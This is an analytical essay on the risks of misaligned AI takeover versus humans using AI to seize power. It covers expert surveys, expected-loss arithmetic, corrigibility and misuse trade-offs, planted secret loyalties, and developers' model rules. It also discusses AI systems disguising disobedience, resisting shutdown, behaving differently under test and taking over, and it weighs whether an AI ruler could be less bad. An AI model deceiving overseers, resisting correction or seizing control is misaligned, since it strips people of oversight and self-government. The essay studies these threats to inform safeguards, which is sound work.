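The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

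These answers are about the value of extra work, which depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much difference one more person could make, as well as on how likely the outcome is. So they don't imply that human takeover is more likely. One more person usually makes less difference as a field grows. Suppose AI takeover has a 20% chance and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while human takeover has a 5% chance and 40 people. If an extra person's effect is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, that person reduces the total risk about six times as much by working on human takeover, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

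The numbers are invented, but fewer people do work on AI-enabled power concentration than on AI takeover. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, though it still ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem. Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that coups were probably second to AI takeover in importance, but that he would direct additional effort to coups first because fewer people work on them. One survey respondent wrote that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

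Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to the sample. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had given them widely read memos in which prominent members of that cluster urged more work on human takeover. Presenting the answers as the views of the field's leaders, he said, amplified opinions that he guessed represent perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks. He was also unsurprised by the negative score for misalignment, since some attendees may have wanted more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget and had to take resources from something.

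One of the organisers replied that attendees had voted for many of the most prominent memos, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any. This weakens the claim that the memos produced the result, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Kulveit's criticism is mainly a reason not to treat +0.78 as the view of the whole field. It has less bearing on the point that people can want more work on a danger they consider less likely.

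In a 2021 survey, 75 researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among several scenarios for how it happened. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for anything else. Three of the five involved misaligned AI taking control, and the median total for those three was 50%. The remaining half covered every other kind of catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate of human takeover. Respondents weren't confident in their answers, rating their certainty at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

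Estimates varied even more widely in a forecasting tournament that included people outside AI safety. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting other events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers and seven people who answered zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### Whether a human or an AI ruler would be worse

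Writing for Forethought, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that life often still does. Developers, however, decide what to reward in an AI system and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. As a result, he argues, today's models are kinder and more honest than most people. He also thinks an AI is less likely to be sadistic or to want revenge. An AI capable of taking over the world should also make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the ruler could avoid some of these mistakes by taking advice from such an AI.

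Which outcome would be worse depends on the kind of AI or person that would seize power, and neither is likely to be typical. Suppose four possible AI systems would score 0, 5, 9 and 10 out of 10 as rulers, and four possible people would score 3, 4, 6 and 7. The AI systems average 6 and the people average 5. But if only the worst in each group would seize power, the human ruler would be better, scoring 3 to the AI's 0.

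Davidson accepts that this counts against AI rulers, since he is less certain about AI values than human ones. He replies that seizing power depends less on bad goals than on being unwilling to accept correction or respect the law. Developers might fail to instil that restraint in a system whose goals are otherwise good. If such failures occurred at random among the four AI systems, an AI usurper would score 6 on average. The people who try to seize power would still be the ambitious ones, probably including some who are narcissistic or ruthless, so the human usurper would still score 3.

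He also has reservations about his case. Developers will increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which rewards productivity more than kindness. An AI that cared mostly about finishing projects on time might fill the future with things that people would find worthless. And a human ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone. 80,000 Hours isn't persuaded by this last point, because spite and fanaticism would remain. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do.

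In the replies to the Forethought essay, Hubinger agreed with Davidson's conclusion if alignment turns out to be easy, but not if it turns out to be hard. He expected training that rewards results to make alignment harder, and thought this would make AI takeover both more likely and worse. His reply is strengthened by the fact that a takeover would itself be evidence that alignment was hard. If the easy and hard cases are equally likely, and AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, then nine out of ten AI takeovers happen where alignment was hard. The benign AI ruler that Davidson describes could therefore be quite plausible but still rare among AIs that take over.

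Another critic expected future AI systems to have goals alien to people, because some existing systems had learned goals their trainers never intended. A reader replied that an unintended goal can still be easy to understand, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. The critic agreed, but predicted that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to recognise. The critic admitted that this prediction was based on intuition, so neither side has much evidence about the values an AI in power would have.

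The critics have a stronger case about extinction. Almost no capable person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, such as being loved or feared, comes from other people. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas a cruel dictatorship might end. The main reply was that no ruler has ever had enough power to test whether they would keep humanity alive. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, but a dictator with AI soldiers, workers and companions could replace nearly everyone. Even so, a human ruler has a reason to keep some people alive, and an AI may not.

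One reader suggested that a dictator would also do limited damage on a cosmic scale, since few people have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies. Others doubted this, because many people hold ugly views about how everyone should live, and a ruler might want distant resources for himself. Even if the damage were limited on that scale, the dictator's subjects could still suffer.

AI takeover seems more likely to end in extinction, and human takeover more likely to involve deliberate cruelty. Some people would prefer extinction to a future full of severe suffering, so people could agree on the likely consequences and still disagree about which is worse. Davidson's essay undermines the assumption that a human ruler would obviously be better, but it doesn't show that an AI ruler would be better. One reader thought its arguments favoured human takeover.

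### When the less likely outcome matters more

Each kind of takeover adds its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause to the total expected loss. If AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and a person has a 20% chance of doing so if AI doesn't, then human takeover is more likely, at 18% versus 10%. But if AI takeover would be twice as bad, it contributes more to the expected loss, by a ratio of 20 to 18.

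How bad each outcome would be can also reverse the ranking in the other direction. If p is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, and q is 20%, human takeover contributes more expected harm only if it is at least 2.7 times as bad as AI takeover. Anyone who expects AI takeover to destroy most of the future's value would find that hard to defend. If p and q are both 10%, close to Davidson's rough figures, human takeover has a 9% chance and needs to be only about 11% worse to contribute more. At those odds, the argument over values matters more than the difference in likelihood.

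A participant in Davidson and Finnveden's exchange concluded from this kind of arithmetic that a coup that ruled out AI takeover could be an improvement. If human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover nearly all of it, such a coup would reduce the expected loss whenever the risk of AI takeover was above 10%. But the new ruler's own AI might displace him. If the chance of that is r, the expected loss after the coup is 0.1(1 − r) + r. Even if the risk of AI takeover without a coup is 35%, Shlegeris's figure, the coup reduces the expected loss only if r is below about 28%. A plotter who can't check his AI's loyalty has little reason to think r is that low.

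## Safeguards that reduce one danger and may raise the other

That arithmetic treats the risks of AI takeover and human takeover as fixed, but safeguards can change both, and a measure that lowers one may raise the other. Military AI that obeys every order would also obey a commander who wants to become dictator. If developers instead build AI that refuses orders it judges to be wrong, a coup becomes harder, but the AI also becomes somewhat independent of everyone, including a government whose lawful orders it misjudges.

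### Refusing without resisting

Even an accurate AI would wrongly refuse many lawful orders. Suppose an army's AI receives 10,000 lawful orders and 10 unlawful ones in a year, and correctly judges 99% of the lawful orders and 90% of the unlawful ones. It refuses 100 lawful orders and 9 unlawful ones, so more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. Any government would want to be able to overrule the AI, and a usurper could use the same override. A misaligned system could also disguise its disobedience as respect for the law.

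Whether an AI takes power when it refuses an order depends largely on what it does next. An AI that won't fire on protesters but lets people switch it off has withheld its help without taking power. If it blocks its own shutdown or arrests the commander, it has taken effective control, however good its reasons. Developers can therefore allow an AI to refuse orders but forbid it to resist shutdown or act against the people in charge.

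However, a commander who can retrain the AI can train it to stop refusing. Retraining takes time, and he has no army until he finishes, so courts, legislators or other officers may be able to stop him. Refusal protects people from a usurper for longer if someone other than the commander controls the AI's training.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current methods of aligning AI probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. These methods make AI predictable and useful, including for people who want to cause harm.

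In one family of methods, learning from feedback, people or another AI compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but it would work just as well with a dictator's preferences. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a version in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

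In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then insert patterns that strengthen or weaken those traits. The technique could make a model less inclined to seek power, or more willing to lie for its owner. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so for now it mostly empowers developers and anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

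Corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals from outside, involves the most direct trade-off between the two dangers. It lets developers fix an AI that they discover has the wrong aims, but it also lets whoever controls the system give it new aims, including terrible ones. An AI that firmly keeps its original goals would be harder to misuse, provided those goals were good, but any bad goals would also be harder to correct.

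Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff is inescapable. They argue that an AI is always aligned with somebody, and that misuse harms the people whose goals are left out. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out, so alignment doesn't by definition lead to misuse. This is a fair reply to the claim that alignment must lead to misuse, but it offers little practical protection. People's goals conflict, so someone has to decide how the AI weighs them. The two also accept that developers could later overwrite such broad alignment with goals of their own.

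They consider robustness more promising. A robust model behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it, and research on robustness doesn't give anyone finer control over the model's goals. However, a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also recommend AI control, a set of methods for staying safe even if a system is trying to subvert them, and above all good governance. Slowing a race between developers, or requiring independent risk assessments before release, should reduce both dangers.

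Their case is tentative, since they examine only a few techniques and call the matter speculative. It also doesn't imply that developers should stop aligning AI. A method that cut the risk of AI takeover by ten percentage points and raised the risk of human takeover by one would be worth using unless human takeover were more than ten times as bad as AI takeover.

### Measures that work against both

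Davidson doubts that protecting against human takeover typically makes AI takeover more likely. If winning the AI race could make someone a dictator, developers have more to gain from winning, and those who lose may end up under the winner's rule. Safeguards that prevent dictatorship would therefore give developers less reason to rush.

He also lists specific measures he expects to reduce both risks. Most of them work because a plotter and a misaligned AI need to do similar things.

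| Measure | Effect on a misaligned AI | Effect on a human plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | May reveal aims nobody intended | May reveal a loyalty somebody planted |
| Protecting weights from tampering | Makes it harder to pass its aims on to a successor | Makes it harder to insert a secret loyalty |
| Clear rules for government and military AI | Leave less room to exceed its role unnoticed | Leave less room to give it improper orders |
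| Transparency about capabilities and computing power | Warns outsiders that a system could be dangerous | Warns outsiders that someone is gaining a decisive lead |

How much these measures help depends on whom they restrain. A company could guard its weights against foreign spies and junior staff while letting its chief executive do as he liked with them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds even against senior executives. They also want several independent groups to test whether models follow the rules set for them. An audit whose results go only to the chief executive might reveal a misaligned model, but it would do little to expose his own plot to seize power.

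They also propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If 10% of the force would be enough, as Davidson thinks, a country would need at least eleven commanders. Dividing command this way is hard to reconcile with having a commander-in-chief, unless his most dangerous orders require someone else's approval. A divided army might also respond more slowly to an invasion.

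Davidson is less sure about transparency. He doesn't think any company deserves to be trusted to win the race and solve alignment, but someone who did trust one that much might worry that disclosure would hinder it.

A leader trying to seize power might abolish the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but point out that a leader couldn't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know which of them will prevail also have a reason to agree on limits now.

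### When fear of AI gives people more power

Some of the most forceful responses to misaligned AI would reduce the number of organisations developing AI. The boldest is a single national project. Without domestic rivals, its managers could delay a model that failed a safety test. But no rival companies would be there to examine its models, and whoever controlled the project would control the country's best AI. Davidson guesses that centralisation would lower the risk from misalignment and raise the risk of human takeover.

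As an invented example, suppose that with several companies competing, AI takeover has a 30% chance, and human takeover has a 5% chance if AI takeover doesn't happen. The combined risk is 33.5%. If replacing the companies with a single project lowers the first figure to 15% but raises the second to 20%, the combined risk is 32%. The total hardly changes, but human takeover's share of it rises from about a tenth to more than half. A single project that still had to race a foreign rival might not halve the risk of AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless it proves necessary to reduce other risks, and would build protections against coups into any centralised project.

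Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to steal the model and retrain it. But executives or officials could also cite security to demand exclusive access to the best systems, and people without access can't notice that a model is misaligned or serves one person. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the weights secret while publishing what the model can do and whom it must obey. Releasing the weights to everyone would prevent a monopoly and help independent safety researchers, but as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

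Emergency powers are meant for cases where a company can't contain its own AI. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace they would need almost two years, although they could presumably work faster in a crisis. Two bills in the US Congress would create emergency authority to act in such cases. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security. An official who can shut down a runaway system within hours might prevent a disaster, but could also shut down every company except the one loyal to the president. Having shutdown orders expire after a few days unless a court renewed them would make them much less useful to someone trying to seize power, while leaving them nearly as useful in an emergency.

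The US government has already shown it can take a leading model off the market. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

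There is a good case for government control. Competing companies have reasons to release models too early, and several lost control of AI agents in 2026. Leaving the companies alone wouldn't keep power dispersed either, because a few executives would still control the strongest systems. An elected government at least answers to voters and courts.

But companies that depend on officials' goodwill to sell their products may find it hard to refuse their other requests, such as one for a model that favours the president. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening if the government doesn't explain its decisions. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. None of this shows that anyone was trying to seize power, and the withdrawal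 lasted less than three weeks. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using it internally, where a misaligned system could influence its successors.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, executives and officials form a committee to oversee a company's AI after evidence emerges that it is misaligned. In one ending, the committee lets the company carry on, and the AI takes over. In the other, the committee slows development, and the company builds AI that people can control. The committee is then in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, so everyone else's freedom depends on about ten people. A real danger justified giving them this control, but they keep it after the danger has passed.

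### Whom developers tell their models to obey

AI companies have begun to publish rules for their models' behavior, which must specify when a model should obey and when it should refuse. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, rely on a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both.

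Within those boundaries, a model is supposed to follow instructions even if it doesn't consider them good for the world. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. This limits the danger from a model with mistaken ideas about the good, but leaves the model's users and owners responsible for most of what it does.

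The October 2026 revision requires models to use more judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A model can warn someone that they may regret a decision, but it shouldn't make the decision for them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models must also actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that oversight has been compromised.

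Under OpenAI's own rules, its models should sometimes refuse the company's instructions. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) places the most basic rules at a "root" level, which even the company's own messages to a model can't override. Most of these rules are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Mowshowitz considers the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged in the new version. So a model should refuse an employee who orders it to help with an illegal coup.

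But OpenAI writes the root rules and can change them. It also promises that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used" and that it won't let its models erode participation in civic processes. A chief executive willing to break those promises could try to retrain the model. For now he would have to get past many people, because a broad group of staff from across the company approves changes to the Model Spec. That protection would weaken if AI replaced those staff, and a model's secret loyalty would never appear in the published rules anyway.

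Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. These rules directly address misalignment. Whether they also restrain someone trying to seize power depends on who counts as the human in control, because an authorised person who can stop a model for safety could also stop one that was obstructing his coup. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

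The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals more directly with someone inside the company trying to seize power. Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it must not use deception, sabotage or escape to prevent legitimate correction or shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive.

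This means the model refuses but does not resist, and it also leaves more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model of good character might recognise a coup that no rule covered. It might also mistake a lawful emergency for a coup, or believe a plotter who claimed to be preventing one. And a model that doesn't resist wouldn't stop a thief from retraining it.

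Written rules only help if models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. Publishing the rules still has some value, because it lets outsiders identify violations. If a model helps an official evade an election law, for example, OpenAI can't plausibly call that intended behaviour.

### Binding the people in charge

A rule that the developer can rewrite offers limited protection against the developer, so some proposals rely on an authority outside the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law, and that AI systems doing AI research refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. An AI that follows the law doesn't have to invent its own morality, and its owner can't change the law alone, at least in a working democracy.

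However, the law may not forbid everything a plotter needs. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, engineers want to give an AI system that does research ethical limits, but managers object that this would reduce productivity. The system is instead trained to follow any legal instruction, and it could later obey an order to plant a loyalty in the next generation of AI systems because no law prohibits that. A specific ban would close this gap. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts would be harder to protect against, because he could make his coup legal as he went along, and law-following AI would then help him enforce his laws.

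Another approach is to require several parties to approve any change to a powerful system's aims. Suppose the company, the legislature, a court, the armed forces and an outside auditor each independently have a 10% chance of siding with a usurper. If any one of them could retrain the system alone, the chance that at least one would do so for the usurper would be 41%. If three had to agree, the chance would fall below 1%.

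Approval rules can also delay a necessary correction. If each of five parties has a 90% chance of approving an urgent repair in time, all five will do so only 59% of the time, but at least three will do so 99% of the time. Requiring three approvals is therefore much safer than requiring one and much more practical than requiring five. These figures assume that the parties are independent. A president who had appointed most of them could easily get three approvals, and a misaligned AI that advised all five could mislead them together.

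Pistillo and colleagues propose a way to test whether human approval is an effective check. Under their reporting standard, AI companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as deploying a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. Testers would then mix flawed proposals with real ones and record how many of the flawed ones people rejected. They would also plant faults in the agents' work and count how many both AI monitors and human reviewers missed. US airport security tests its luggage screeners in a similar way, by displaying images of fictitious weapons on their screens.

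Companies would also report how long people take to stop a misbehaving agent, and how much computing power agents can use for experiments without permission. An agent with enough computing power could pursue its own research without approval. The standard would break down the level of automation by type of task, since a company-wide average can hide a line of research that AI runs from start to finish.

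Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do, because people, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Companies might also withhold the most important evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic was partly redacted and did not include a planned check of how much computing power went to safety. Pistillo and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, and want independent or government assessors to examine the companies' reports.

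One proposal is for companies to report confidentially to the government, which would keep sensitive details from thieves and rivals. But a president would then know which company had the most capable agents and the weakest human checks, while the public and his opponents might not. Giving the legislature the same reports would reduce that advantage. Tests that use planted flaws also measure whether people notice bad proposals, not whom those people serve. A chief executive's closest allies could reject every planted flaw and still approve a model secretly loyal to him.
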